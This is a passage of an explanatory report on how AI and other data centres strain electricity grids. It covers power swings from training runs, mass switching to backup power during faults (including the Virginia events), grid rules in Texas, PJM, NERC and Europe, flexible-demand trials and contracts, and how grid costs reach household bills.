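UNECE attributes the threat to rapid swings in AI demand. These swings occur, but engineers have much better records of a different problem, in which many data centres switch to backup power at the same moment. Both ordinary and AI data centres do this.

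### Chips that pause together

The chips in a training run draw much less power when they pause to exchange results than when they are computing. None can start the next step until the exchange is finished, so the whole site's demand repeatedly falls and jumps back for weeks.

ENTSO-E puts these swings at 30–60% within milliseconds. In a 100 MW data centre with a PUE of 1.3, the computers draw about 77 MW, so demand would swing by 23 to 46 MW. *NERC's level 3 alert puts data centres on notice* (Bonner, 2026) quotes a director at Wärtsilä Energy Storage who says that AI sites can go from zero to full power in a few milliseconds, and can do so every 10 milliseconds. Wärtsilä sells equipment that smooths such swings, so ENTSO-E's range is the safer guide.

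Answering chatbot users' questions draws power more steadily than training does, and ENTSO-E cites a projection that it will overtake training as the main AI workload by 2030. If so, a smaller share of AI demand will swing in this way, although the biggest training runs may still grow.

A swing of 46 MW is small for a national grid, but resonance can magnify its effect. Generators in distant parts of a grid behave a little like weights joined by springs. After a disturbance they sway against each other, typically once every one to ten seconds, and the motion normally dies away. If a training run's demand rises and falls in the same rhythm, each cycle reinforces the motion. Power flows between regions can then rise and fall by more than the data centre's own demand does, for as long as the run keeps that rhythm.

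ENTSO-E reports that data centres have already caused oscillations, and cites a study of an oscillation at 14.7 cycles a second. That is much too fast to match the slow oscillations between distant regions. It is evidence that a data centre can cause an oscillation, but not that one has made a whole continent's grid oscillate.

### Sites that leave the grid together

The other mechanism starts with an ordinary fault:

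1. Lightning or a broken component causes a short circuit on a power line. Voltage in the area drops for a few hundredths of a second, until circuit breakers isolate the line.
2. Data centres nearby detect the dip. In each one an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries with fast electronics, takes over the computers.
3. The grid loses the combined demand of all these sites, while power stations go on generating as much as before.
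4. The surplus power speeds up the generators, which raises the frequency. Voltage also rises, because the lines are carrying less power.
5. High voltage or frequency can make other data centres and some generators disconnect to protect themselves. If too many generators do so, the surplus becomes a shortage, and the grid has to cut off customers.

From the building owner's point of view, step 2 is what should happen. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) explains that manufacturers design most data-centre equipment around a standard curve of the voltages that computers can tolerate. The curve protects the computers but was not intended to keep large sites connected during grid faults. The same curve applies almost everywhere, so neighbouring sites tend to react alike. Companies also copy their designs from one campus to the next, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a POWER Magazine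 commentary by Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon.

How long the load stays off the grid depends on the backup equipment. A battery UPS usually returns the computers to grid power soon after the voltage recovers. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel connected to a diesel engine, and staff typically have to switch these back by hand, which can take hours. Many sites also count voltage dips and stay on backup until somebody reconnects them if they detect, for example, three dips within a minute.

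Removing the backup equipment would not solve the problem. Some AI training sites have no UPS because they can save their progress regularly and restart after an interruption. ENTSO-E gives a Microsoft data centre in Atlanta as an example. When the voltage falls too far, the servers' own power supplies still switch off, and the grid loses the load. Cryptocurrency mines also cut their demand during voltage dips, although they generally have no backup power. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, has reviewed how this happens (NERC, 2026).

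A site can also disturb the grid before it disconnects and when it reconnects. Some UPS systems draw constant power during a voltage dip, so at 80% of normal voltage they draw 25% more current, which lowers the voltage further. If hundreds of megawatts of load then reconnect simultaneously, the frequency may fall far enough to make the same sites disconnect again.

### How fast the frequency changes

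When demand suddenly disappears, the frequency at first rises at a rate of

df/dt = ΔP × f₀ / (2E)

where ΔP is the lost demand in megawatts, f₀ is the normal frequency and E is the energy stored in all the spinning machines, in megawatt-seconds (MW·s). One megawatt-second is the energy that a megawatt delivers in one second.

Suppose a 50 Hz grid has 23,000 MW·s of energy stored in its spinning machines, a plausible value for an island the size of Ireland, and loses 500 MW of load. Each second, the surplus adds 500 MW·s to the machines, or about 2.2% of what they already hold. The energy of a spinning object grows with the square of its speed, so the speed rises by only half as much, about 1.1%, which is why the formula contains a 2. The frequency rises by the same percentage as the speed, so it starts to climb at about 0.54 Hz a second. With ten times the stored energy, it would climb a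 tenth as fast.

| Lost demand | Stored energy | Initial rise in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 23,000 MW·s | 0.54 Hz a second |
| 500 MW | 230,000 MW·s | 0.054 Hz a second |
| 1,500 MW | 23,000 MW·s | 1.63 Hz a second |
| 1,500 MW | 230,000 MW·s | 0.16 Hz a second |

The formula applies only to the first moments, before anything responds. Power stations then reduce their output, batteries can start charging, and the frequency rises more slowly. But in the third row, the frequency would pass 51 Hz in about 0.6 seconds if nothing responded, too fast for a person to act.

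The same formula suggests that training swings have little direct effect on frequency. If demand on the smaller grid swung smoothly between 100 MW above and 100 MW below its average once a second, the frequency would move by less than 0.02 Hz either way. Without resonance, the swings are more of a problem for local voltage and nearby equipment.

### Grids with a lot of wind and solar power

For frequency, the formula supports UNECE's claim that AI data centres can have a bigger effect on grids with a lot of renewable generation. Wind turbines and solar panels feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices that normally add no inertia. When they replace gas or coal plants, E shrinks and the same loss of load changes the frequency faster. Hydropower is also renewable, but its heavy spinning generators add inertia, so the effect depends on the type of generator.

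Voltage depends more on local conditions. Conventional power stations also help to keep the voltage steady in the area around them. If they close and nothing replaces that support, the voltage shifts more when a nearby data centre changes its demand. A country with plenty of inertia overall can therefore still have weak voltage support near a cluster of data centres.

Data centres may themselves reduce inertia. The motors in traditional cooling systems spin in step with the grid and contribute a little stored energy. ENTSO-E points out that modern cooling systems connect through electronics, so they do not provide this energy.

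Even so, grids with a lot of renewable power can respond within a fraction of a second, contrary to what UN News reported. In the earlier example of the smaller grid losing 500 MW of load, the frequency would reach 50.27 Hz after half a second with no response. If batteries began to absorb 400 MW after 0.2 seconds, it would reach only 50.14 Hz. Wind and solar farms can also help, because losing load leaves the grid with too much power and their inverters can reduce output very quickly. Operators can also install synchronous condensers, heavy spinning machines that supply inertia and support voltage without burning fuel.

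These remedies work only if somebody has paid for them and set them up correctly. A battery that is already full cannot absorb a surplus, and an older inverter may itself disconnect during a disturbance. UNECE is right that the same data centres pose a greater risk to low-inertia grids, but how much greater depends on the equipment the operator has.

ENTSO-E warns that if data centres keep disconnecting suddenly, operators may have to limit the share of renewables on the grid at any one time. They would do this to keep more spinning generators running. Data centres could then reduce the use of wind and solar power even without causing a blackout.

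### The losses in Virginia

The best-documented event took place on the evening of 10 July 2024. PJM, the regional grid operator, places it in the Virginia zone of the utility Dominion, though NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* does not name the state.

A piece of lightning-protection equipment failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Automatic controls then switched the line back on several times, which utilities do routinely because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, last only a moment. The utility's protection worked correctly every time, but the fault remained, so the area went through six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, and in the worst-affected area the voltage fell to 25–40% of normal.

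The customers' own equipment took about 1,500 MW of data-centre load off the grid. Most of the lasting loss, about 1,260 MW, came at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, when the dip counters in many data centres reached three. These sites stayed off the grid for hours.

The effect on the wider system was mild. Frequency rose from 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The rise was small because Virginia belongs to a grid that covers most of eastern North America and has a great deal of stored energy. Voltage was more of a concern. It reached 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that normally raises it.

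Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data-centre owners, says that data centres "nearly caused blackouts" in Virginia in 2024 and Ireland in 2022. NERC, however, found that neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level in the Virginia event, and that it caused no significant operating problems. The claim is more plausible for Ireland, because its small grid has much less stored energy.

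A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in Dominion's area on 17 February 2025. Savalia cites a later report in which NERC counted two losses of more than 1,000 MW and many of more than 100 MW across North America in 2025. In Texas, the number of such events has risen since 2023.

The event of 22 July 2026 was more than twice as large. At 7:56 a.m., a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, data centres with a demand of 2,970 MW switched to backup power, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW of data centres to disconnect. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, a drop of 3.8%. The two disconnections add up to slightly more than this, perhaps because some load had already returned.

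PJM reduced generation and brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes, well under the 30 that the standards allow. At the time, it reported no significant effect on reliability. By September, one of its directors was calling such events "unsustainable" (PJM, 2026), and in November PJM wrote that they had posed serious threats to the grid. By then it had a reason to stress the danger, because it was asking for new rules, but its earlier account had already described large swings in voltage and frequency.

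The second wave is the most worrying detail because one loss of load caused another, which is how a cascading failure begins, although this one stopped after two steps. The incident also happened on a grid that gets most of its electricity from gas, nuclear and coal, whereas UN News described such disconnections as happening on grids that depend on renewables.

None of the published findings on these events identifies AI training as the cause. Northern Virginia has many data centres that run ordinary internet services, and NERC described the load lost in 2024 only as data-centre load. AI matters here mainly because it adds so much load. PJM (2026) reports that it already serves around 10 GW of computing sites of 50 MW or more, and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. If the new sites use the same settings as the old ones, a single fault could disconnect much more than 3,800 MW.

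### What operators can and cannot see

Data-centre owners and their suppliers often keep equipment specifications confidential. Meier and colleagues note that this makes it hard for grid operators to predict the voltage at which a site will disconnect. Planners can use the industry's standard voltage curve as a rough substitute.

The owners may not know much more about their future demand. The Wärtsilä director told Bonner that developers commonly had no forecast of how a planned site's load would vary, and that some had only a simulated one. In such cases, requiring companies to disclose what they know would not be enough, and somebody would also have to measure how the load varies once the site is running.

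Standard control-room systems are also too slow to show the fastest problems. Many refresh only every few seconds, so they cannot show an oscillation at 14.7 cycles a second. ENTSO-E recommends phasor measurement units, which take many precisely timed readings every second.

UNECE's main proposal is a real-time exchange of information between data centres and grid operators. This would help with slower problems, because operators could learn when a large training run will start, or how much load is running on backup and when it will return. But a 42-millisecond voltage dip ends too quickly for an operator to read a message about it and respond. To prevent sudden disconnections, operators need the equipment settings months in advance, so they can simulate a fault and correct the settings before a real one occurs.

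NERC has reached much the same view. On 4 May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its most urgent kind, after seeing large losses of load and oscillations that left operators almost no time to respond, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). It had already found, through an earlier, less urgent alert, that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these sites.

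NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), the text of the alert, sets out seven actions for grid companies:

- Collect the data needed to simulate each site, including its UPS settings, how fast its demand can change and whether it trains AI models.
- Study how much load a single fault could remove, and where this would make the grid unstable.
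- Repeat the studies when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a different use, for instance from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.
- Test new sites before they enter normal service, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10% while the computers are running.
- Fix weaknesses on the grid's side, and work with owners to help their sites stay connected.
- Install recorders that capture how a site behaves during a fault.
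- Set up direct communication with the sites, so that control rooms can give them instructions.

The alert does not make these actions mandatory, although Bonner describes them that way. Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August 2026, but they face no penalty if they do not carry out the actions. The alert went to grid companies and not to data-centre owners, whose equipment causes the disconnections.

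### The remedies and what they cost

The most important remedy is better ride-through. A data centre can let its batteries supply the computers during a dip, provided that it returns to the grid promptly and smoothly afterwards. In the 2024 event, changing or removing the dip counters might have prevented most of the lasting loss. NERC advises grid companies to consider data centres when they decide how often to try reconnecting a line. If the attempts on the Virginia line had been further apart, fewer counters would have reached three within a minute. Savalia also wants grid companies to tell data centre owners what pattern of attempts to expect.

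No known public estimate covers the total cost of improving ride-through. According to Savalia, some sites need only new settings, others need software changes from their suppliers, and others need a redesign that takes years. Some existing equipment cannot provide ride-through at all. Owners also give up some protection, because a disturbance can travel further into the building before the backup takes over. It is therefore cheapest to require ride-through before a site is built.

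Grid operators have faced a similar problem with wind and solar farms, many of which used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of how their owners had set the inverters. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019, and mandatory standards followed. This precedent suggests that engineers can solve the problem, but that voluntary guidelines may not be enough.

Ramp limits address the swings by capping how quickly a site's demand may rise or fall. Under a limit of 20 MW a minute, a 200 MW data centre would take at least ten minutes to reach full power. An owner can plan for that when a training run starts or ends, but the pauses within a run change demand far too quickly to meet the limit. A strict limit forces the owner either to install equipment that absorbs the swings or to change how the chips work.

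On-site batteries can absorb these power swings. Covering a 50 MW drop for two seconds takes about 28 kilowatt-hours of storage, less than a typical electric car battery holds. The difficulty is that the battery must absorb or release 50 MW almost instantly, and if the swing came every five seconds, it would do this more than 17,000 times a day. Most of the cost is therefore in electronics and wear, and a UPS battery meant for rare emergencies may not be suitable.

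Software can smooth demand without a battery. It can stagger the pauses so that different groups of chips wait at different times, or it can keep power steady by giving waiting chips calculations whose results are discarded. These extra calculations waste electricity. If computers draw 77 MW for nine seconds and half that for one second, filling the gap raises their consumption by about 5%. Staggering wastes less, but it can slow a training run whose chips all need each other's results. ENTSO-E cites work by Google on reducing such fluctuations.

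An operator can also accept the risk of suddenly losing the load and keep more reserves ready, as it does for large power stations. This requires no cooperation from data centres, but the cost falls on the grid and grows with the size of the cluster.

### How far the rules require any of this

Texas has gone furthest. *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the state's ride-through requirements for large loads took effect on 1 August 2026, and that in November the first sites built to them were about to open. Cooper, who runs a company that develops power equipment, argues that the rules protect the grid without slowing construction. That may prove true, but nobody can observe how the sites behave in a real fault until they open.

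In the rest of the United States, binding rules are still pending. In June 2026, FERC told PJM it was concerned that PJM's terms of service set no ride-through or ramp requirements for large loads. A month later, six days before the largest event, FERC ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year. NERC's members approved a first set in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM then sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

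| Where | Sites covered | Ride-through requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Large loads | In force since 1 August 2026 |
| PJM | 50 MW or more | Proposed from 16 January 2027; existing sites would have at least a year to comply |
| North America (NERC) | 50 MW or more, connected at 100 kilovolts or above | Not in the first set of standards; expected in 2027 |
| Most of Europe | None | None yet |

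PJM's proposal matters most of these for the sites that have caused the trouble so far, because it covers existing data centres as well as new ones. PJM says its rules would have reduced the impact of the July event if the sites had followed them. The rules would not yet limit the swings from AI training, because PJM plans to develop ramp requirements later.

Ten 40 MW sites with identical settings can drop 400 MW as suddenly as one large campus, but none of them would have to comply under the 50 MW threshold. NERC's draft criteria in the spring would have registered sites of 20 MW or more.

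Europe is further behind. ENTSO-E says most European countries have no standards that require large users to support the grid during a fault. Ireland and Belgium are discussing changes to their national codes, and ENTSO-E wants new requirements to cover ride-through, ramp rates, voltage control, oscillations and a controlled return after a fault. Until such rules take effect, developers in most of Europe can legally build a large AI data centre that disconnects during even a minor grid disturbance. The grid operator can still negotiate stricter terms in the connection agreement, and has the most leverage before it connects the site.

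## Whether flexible data centres would ease the shortage

A grid operator can also require a data centre, in its connection agreement, to cut demand in the few hours when the grid is full. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, estimates that the United States could add 76 GW of new demand this way with little new generating capacity. The study did not check whether local lines could deliver the power. The best-documented trials of such cuts used computing clusters that draw no more power than about 90 American homes.

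### Why cutting back frees capacity

A grid built for the busiest hour of the year has capacity to spare most of the time. In the 22 American grid areas that Norris and colleagues studied, average demand is about 53% of the peak.

In the earlier example, the district's lines can safely carry 500 MW and its existing customers draw up to 450 MW. A 100 MW data centre fits whenever the other customers draw 400 MW or less. If they exceed 400 MW for 60 hours a year, by 25 MW on average, the data centre would have to cut its use by 1,500 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, or 0.17% of what it would use at constant full power. It would never have to go below 50 MW. If it couldn't cut its use at those times, it would have to wait for a new line.

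The cuts grow quickly with the size of the site. A 200 MW data centre in the same district would have to cut back whenever the others drew more than 300 MW, which could happen on most winter evenings. At the peak, it would have to cut its demand by three-quarters.

### The 76 GW estimate

Norris and colleagues used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in areas that account for 95% of the country's peak demand. They treated each area's highest summer and winter demand in those years as the most it could supply. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted any demand above the limit as energy the new load would have to go without. A new load of 76 GW, about 10% of current peak demand, would go without 0.25% of its energy in an average year.

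For a site that runs constantly, 0.25% of a year's energy equals 22 hours at full load. The cuts would be partial, spread over 85 hours a year and lasting 1.7 hours on average.

| Energy given up | New load | Equivalent at full load | Hours with any cut | Hours with a cut above 25% | Hours with a cut above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 22 hours | 85 | 35 | 12 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 44 hours | 177 | 71 | 22 |
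| 1% | 126 GW | 88 hours | 366 | 142 | 43 |
| 5% | 215 GW | 438 hours | 1,848 | 721 | 204 |

Some hours would require much deeper cuts than the average. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) write in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* that cuts of roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for up to 100 GW. Those numbers are close to the 0.5% row, but 25% is only the average cut in that row, and 71 of the 177 hours need more. In the busiest hour of the nine years, existing customers would reach the limit on their own, so all of the new load in that area would have to stop drawing power from the grid.

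Each further gigawatt also requires more cuts than the last. Going from 76 to 98 GW adds 22 GW of load and about 2,600 GWh of lost energy, equivalent to about 120 hours at full load for each gigawatt added. Data centres that connect early could therefore face more interruptions as others join, unless their contracts set a limit.

The capacity is not always where developers want it. In PJM's area, Norris and colleagues found room for 13.3 GW at the 0.25% level and 23.6 GW at 1%. Both figures are below the 30 GW at the top of PJM's forecast for new data centres by 2030.

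Most importantly, the researchers left out the transmission network, so their estimate does not show whether crowded places such as Northern Virginia or Dublin could take more data centres. They also left out how quickly power stations can start and change their output. They assumed that the grid could supply as much power in April and October as at the summer peak, although owners often close plants for maintenance in those months.

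Some other simplifications make the estimate too low. The researchers did not count the generating capacity that utilities keep above the highest demand they expect, though its main purpose is to cover breakdowns. The researchers caution that their results do not accurately estimate how much load the system can take. The study is good evidence that American power stations have spare capacity in most hours, but much weaker evidence that 76 GW of data centres could connect.

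### Ways to cut demand

The cheapest methods use software and suit AI training best. An operator can pause a training job and resume it later from the last saved point, run it on fewer chips, or cap each chip's power, which slows the job. The same methods work for large batches of requests that nobody is waiting for, such as summarising an archive overnight.

Chatbot users will not wait hours for an answer, but their requests can go to another data centre, though only if it has idle chips and its own grid is not also under strain. This matters because answering users accounts for about 60% of an AI model's annual energy use and training for 30%, according to an estimate cited by Norris and colleagues.

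In rented data-centre space, the owner controls the building but usually not the tenants' computers. Each tenant would have to agree to slow its work and would want a share of the reward. Such sites account for most of the growth that ENTSO-E expects, so software may be hardest to use where European demand is growing most.

Sites can use batteries, generators and cooling to cut their demand on the grid, whatever kind of computing they do. Replacing 25 MW takes 75 MWh of batteries for three hours and 250 MWh for ten, so batteries are better suited to short evening peaks than to a long cold spell. Generators can run for as long as they have fuel. A site can also chill water at night and use it for cooling at the peak, but with a PUE of 1.3, everything other than the computers takes only 23% of the power, so cooling alone could not provide a 25% cut.

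UNECE also says data centres could supply waste heat. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, which a nearby district heating network can deliver to homes, usually after heat pumps have raised the temperature. This relieves the electricity grid only if those homes would otherwise use electric heating. Supplying heat can also conflict with flexibility, because a site that cuts its electricity demand by a quarter on a freezing evening produces about a quarter less heat just when homes need it most. The heating network can cover the shortfall if it has stored enough heat in hot-water tanks.

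### What the trials achieved

Emerald AI, a start-up that sells software for adjusting AI data centres' demand, led the best-documented trials and employs most of the researchers who reported the results. Colangelo and colleagues describe the Phoenix trial, and *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes the other two.

| Trial | Size | Result | Duration |
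|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 chips, about 100 kW | 25% cut | 3 hours on each of two days |
| London, December 2025 | 96 chips, 130 kW | Cuts of 10–40% | 2 to 10 hours |
| Virginia to Chicago | 80 chips and 60 kW at each site | Chicago took on 3.1 kW | 3 hours |

In Phoenix, the local utilities required the cluster to reduce its power over 15 minutes, hold the lower level for three hours and return without overshooting its earlier demand. It did so on both days, and every job stayed within its allowed slowdown. The researchers measured only the chips' power, so the cut for the whole site was probably less than 25%.

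The London trial was harder because the software had no advance information about which jobs would start or finish. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, and the British network company National Grid sent 22 requests over five days, some without warning. One simulated the surge in demand when television viewers switch on kettles during a break in a football match. In response to another, modelled on a lightning strike in 2019, the cluster cut its power use by about 30% within 40 seconds, which is fast enough for some emergency reserves but far too slow to replace good ride-through.

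In the third trial, the team limited the power of a cluster in Virginia, and software redirected some requests to Chicago. This moved 3.1 kW of demand, about what one electric kettle uses. Williams and colleagues refer to "live" traffic in their introduction, but they generated the requests with a testing tool. Users in Virginia would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for a response to begin.

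The trials show that the software can follow a utility's instructions. They used at most 256 chips, so they could not test a training run in which tens of thousands of chips work in step and slowing one group holds up all the others. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that larger sites will also have to coordinate their computers with cooling and electrical equipment.

Larger tests have begun or are planned. SiliconANGLE reports that a data centre in California "flexed its entire load" during peak demand, which could mean that it left the grid completely or only that the software controlled the whole site. Emerald AI and its partners also plan a 96 MW flexible site in Manassas, Virginia, more than 700 times the size of the London cluster. According to Latitude Media's *How the world's first flexible AI factory will work in tandem*, they intended to open it in the first half of 2026, but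 SiliconANGLE describes it as still to come.

### Contracts with utilities

Technology companies have already promised much larger cuts than the trials tested. *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Google had agreed to 1 GW of demand response, which means using less power when the grid needs it. Google made these commitments in long-term contracts with several American utilities, including Indiana Michigan Power, the Tennessee Valley Authority and DTE Energy. To make the cuts, it would limit or shift some of its machine-learning work. Terrell, who runs Google's advanced energy team, concedes that only certain locations can do this and that each has its limits.

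OpenAI made a commitment of the same size for a single campus in Effingham County, Georgia. It expects to need about 3,200 MW there and will cut its use by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high, according to Georgia Power (2026). The 25-year agreement allows the utility to reduce the power it delivers. *OpenAI Secures Approval For 3.2GW Power Deal For Georgia Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reported in August that state regulators had approved the deal. The power will arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*, so it will be at least a year before anyone can see how well the arrangement works.

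The Georgia campus would still get at least 2,200 MW in the worst hour, whereas the 76 GW estimate requires new loads to draw nothing from the grid if demand reaches its record. The utility therefore still needs generation for most of the site. Oladimeji reports that Georgia Power will add the full 3.2 GW. The utility expects the flexibility to reduce what it has to build for later growth.

The two companies' commitments total about 2 GW. For comparison, American wholesale markets had 33 GW of registered demand response from all kinds of customers in 2023, according to Norris and colleagues.

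More contracts are likely, as OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would seek similar arrangements for the other American campuses it develops itself, with terms that vary by site (Geman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*). Santa Clara's municipal utility offers faster and larger connections to data centres that commit to verified flexibility.

The terms are far from standard. Trabish (2026) reports in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that utilities and technology companies were still looking for common operating guidelines in June 2026. Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI launched a coalition for flexible data centres in September. It has 18 members, according to *Data centers can be good citizens* (Sivaram, 2026). In Europe, Agora Energiewende recommends common templates for flexible connection agreements.

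### What an hour of computing is worth

UNECE blames economic incentives for how little flexibility data centres provide, and past experience supports this. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2012 that some data centres could take part in demand response without affecting their service, but few did. Norris and colleagues explain that most programmes paid too little to cover the necessary systems and the lost computing.

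A rough calculation shows why. At a PUE of 1.3, a 1.5-kilowatt AI chip uses about 1.95 kilowatts of a site's power, so one megawatt serves about 513 chips. Suppose, for illustration, that the owner rents out each chip for $3 an hour and pays $80 per MWh for electricity. Switching off one megawatt for an hour would lose about $1,540 in rent and save $80, so a utility would have to pay about $1,460 to cover the difference, or about 18 times the price of the electricity.

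The actual cost may be lower, because the owner can pause the least valuable jobs first, and cutting a chip's power slightly often slows it only a little. But if customers want all the computing the site can provide, it has no spare hours in which to make up the work lost during a pause.

Cryptocurrency miners earn much less from each unit of electricity than AI data centres do, and can be more willing to cut their use. Norris and colleagues mention a mining company in Texas that at times cut its load by 95%, and in one month earned more from demand response, which pays customers to use less power, than from Bitcoin.

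For a new AI data centre, an earlier connection is worth far more than any likely payment. A site that gives up 22 hours a year for 25 years, the length of OpenAI's contract, loses about 23 days of computing. If flexibility lets the site open a month sooner, the owner gains more computing than it gives up. This holds however much revenue each chip brings in, provided that an hour of computing is worth no more in later years than at the start. The American site that ENTSO-E describes would gain several years, though partly through on-site generation.

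UNECE's explanation therefore fits existing data centres better than new ones. A site that already has a guaranteed connection cannot get connected sooner by becoming flexible, and ordinary payments are unlikely to persuade its owner. A developer at the back of a long queue has a strong incentive to be flexible, but only where the utility offers earlier access in return. LCP Delta's *How to incentivise flexibility in European data centres* (2026) also identifies cultural and contractual barriers, which better prices alone would not remove.

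### Guarantees, diesel and promises

Many data centres promise their customers near-constant service and pay penalties if they fall short. The industry's traditional target of 99.999% availability allows about five minutes of interruption a year. Supporters of flexibility say a site can reduce its power use without interrupting its most critical services. In Phoenix, some jobs could be slowed by up to half, while others had to run at full speed. OpenAI's head of energy policy told Geman that another large company had still been defending the 99.999% standard a year earlier, and added, "I don't think anybody's doing that now".

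This answer is convincing for a company that trains its own models, because it can decide which jobs may wait, but less so for one that rents out computing. The researchers in Phoenix decided with their industry partners how much each job could slow down, without having to persuade a paying customer to accept it. Colangelo and colleagues recognise that customers may need lower prices or better access to chips before they agree.

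Critics also worry that flexible data centres will just switch to diesel generators. Norris and colleagues count on-site generation as flexibility because it relieves the grid as much as pausing computing does. The generators would run for few hours in total, but a heat wave or cold snap can last for days and make every site in a region run them at once. Regulators can limit this by restricting diesel in flexible contracts and requiring batteries or paused computing instead. Pollution rules already limit generator use at many sites.

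Another objection is that companies can abandon voluntary promises when computing becomes more valuable. Capitol Beat's *OpenAI to build massive data center near Savannah* (2026) quotes a critic summarising the industry's position on a Georgia bill as "We promise but don't make it enforceable". The bill appears to have concerned costs rather than flexibility, but an unenforceable promise of flexibility carries the same risk, because the grid operator can no longer easily refuse a site once it is connected.

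The best reply is a contract that does not depend on the company's goodwill. Georgia Power will itself be able to reduce its deliveries to OpenAI. Texas regulators made rapid cuts in power use during grid emergencies a condition of approving an AI data centre beside a wind farm (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). A permitting bill in the US Senate would explicitly let states impose such conditions more widely, Geman reports. If a grid operator plans its lines and power stations around a promised cut, it must be able either to make the cut itself or to charge a penalty larger than the value of the computing. At the prices in the example, that penalty would have to exceed $1,460 per MWh.

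## Who pays for the grid and who gains from the data centres

Even if data centres cut their demand whenever a grid operator asks, utilities will have to build some new lines and power stations for them. Other customers can end up paying part of the cost through their bills. UNECE said it was unresolved who should pay and warned of cross-subsidies. But a new data centre can also lower its neighbours' bills, and in parts of the United States electricity prices have fallen while demand grew.

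### How grid costs reach a bill

An electricity bill covers the electricity itself, the network that delivers it and usually some taxes or levies. In some regions, including PJM's, customers also pay for capacity, which means paying power stations to be available when demand peaks.

Network companies are mostly monopolies, so a regulator decides what they may charge. When a company builds a line, the regulator lets it recover the cost over several decades, plus a return for its investors. Each year's total is split between groups of customers, such as households and heavy industry, according to how much electricity they use overall or at peak times. Dividing a group's share by its expected use gives the charge per unit. If the group uses less than expected, the company normally raises the charge later to make up the difference.

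Developers usually pay for the cable and substation that serve only their own site. The cost of upgrades deeper in the network is harder to assign, because many customers use them. The rating agency Moody's finds that European data-centre operators often pay for their direct connection but not for all the reinforcement it requires (Neiss, 2026, *Moody’s: Rechenzentren erhöhen Druck auf Europas Stromnetze*). Households and other businesses may pay the rest through network charges.

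### When a new customer lowers bills and when it raises them

Suppose a local network costs €100 million a year and its customers use 1,000 GWh, so they pay €100 per MWh. A data centre then applies to connect. At full capacity it would use 200 GWh a year, an average of about 23 MW.

If the existing lines have room, the same €100 million is spread over 1,200 GWh, and everyone's charge falls to about €83 per MWh. If the site needs an upgrade costing €20 million a year, its charges at full use cover that cost exactly, and other customers' bills stay the same. But if the site runs at one-third of full use, it pays only €6.7 million, and other customers pay the remaining €13.3 million.

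A minimum bill reduces this risk by making a customer pay for a set share of the power it reserved, even if it uses less. With an 80% minimum, the data centre would pay €16 million and the other customers would pay the remaining €4 million.

| Situation | Data centre pays | Others pay | Others' charge per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | – | €100 million | €100 |
| Full use, no upgrade | €16.7 million | €83.3 million | €83 |
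| Full use, upgrade | €20 million | €100 million | €100 |
| One-third use, upgrade | €6.7 million | €113.3 million | €113 |
| One-third use, upgrade, 80% minimum bill | €16 million | €104 million | €104 |

The cost of the upgrade matters as much as the level of use. If the upgrade cost €10 million a year, other customers would gain from a data centre that ran at full use, but at €40 million they would lose unless the regulator set a higher rate for the site.

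A power line can last 40 years, but few companies will commit to a site for that long. The upgrade in the example costs €800 million over 40 years, and a 12-year contract with an 80% minimum bill guarantees only €192 million of that. If the data centre closed when the contract ended and nobody took its place, the other customers would owe €20 million a year for another 28 years.

The IEA compares the favourable case to an airline route, where reliable passenger numbers let the airline charge less per ticket. It cautions that data centres may not bring this benefit, because they are likely to need new lines and power stations and to take time to reach full use.

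### Paying more for the same power stations

A data centre can raise other customers' bills even if it pays for all the wires it needs. Where power stations are scarce, its extra demand raises the price of generating capacity for everyone.

A hypothetical region needs 10,000 MW of capacity and buys it at auction for $100 per megawatt per day, so its customers pay $365 million a year. Data centres then add 500 MW of demand, and the price rises to $150. The data centres pay about $27 million a year for their share, but the existing customers pay about $548 million for the same capacity as before, an increase of about $183 million.

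The data centres pay the same price as everyone else, so this isn't a cross-subsidy in the usual sense. The extra money goes to the owners of power stations, most of which were already running. A minimum bill for network costs would not prevent the price increase. Other customers avoid it only if new supply arrives with the new demand.

Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the state legislature's research arm, concluded in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that existing rates assigned costs fairly to the customers who caused them, including data centres. But it estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's costs by 2040.

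### Growing states with falling prices

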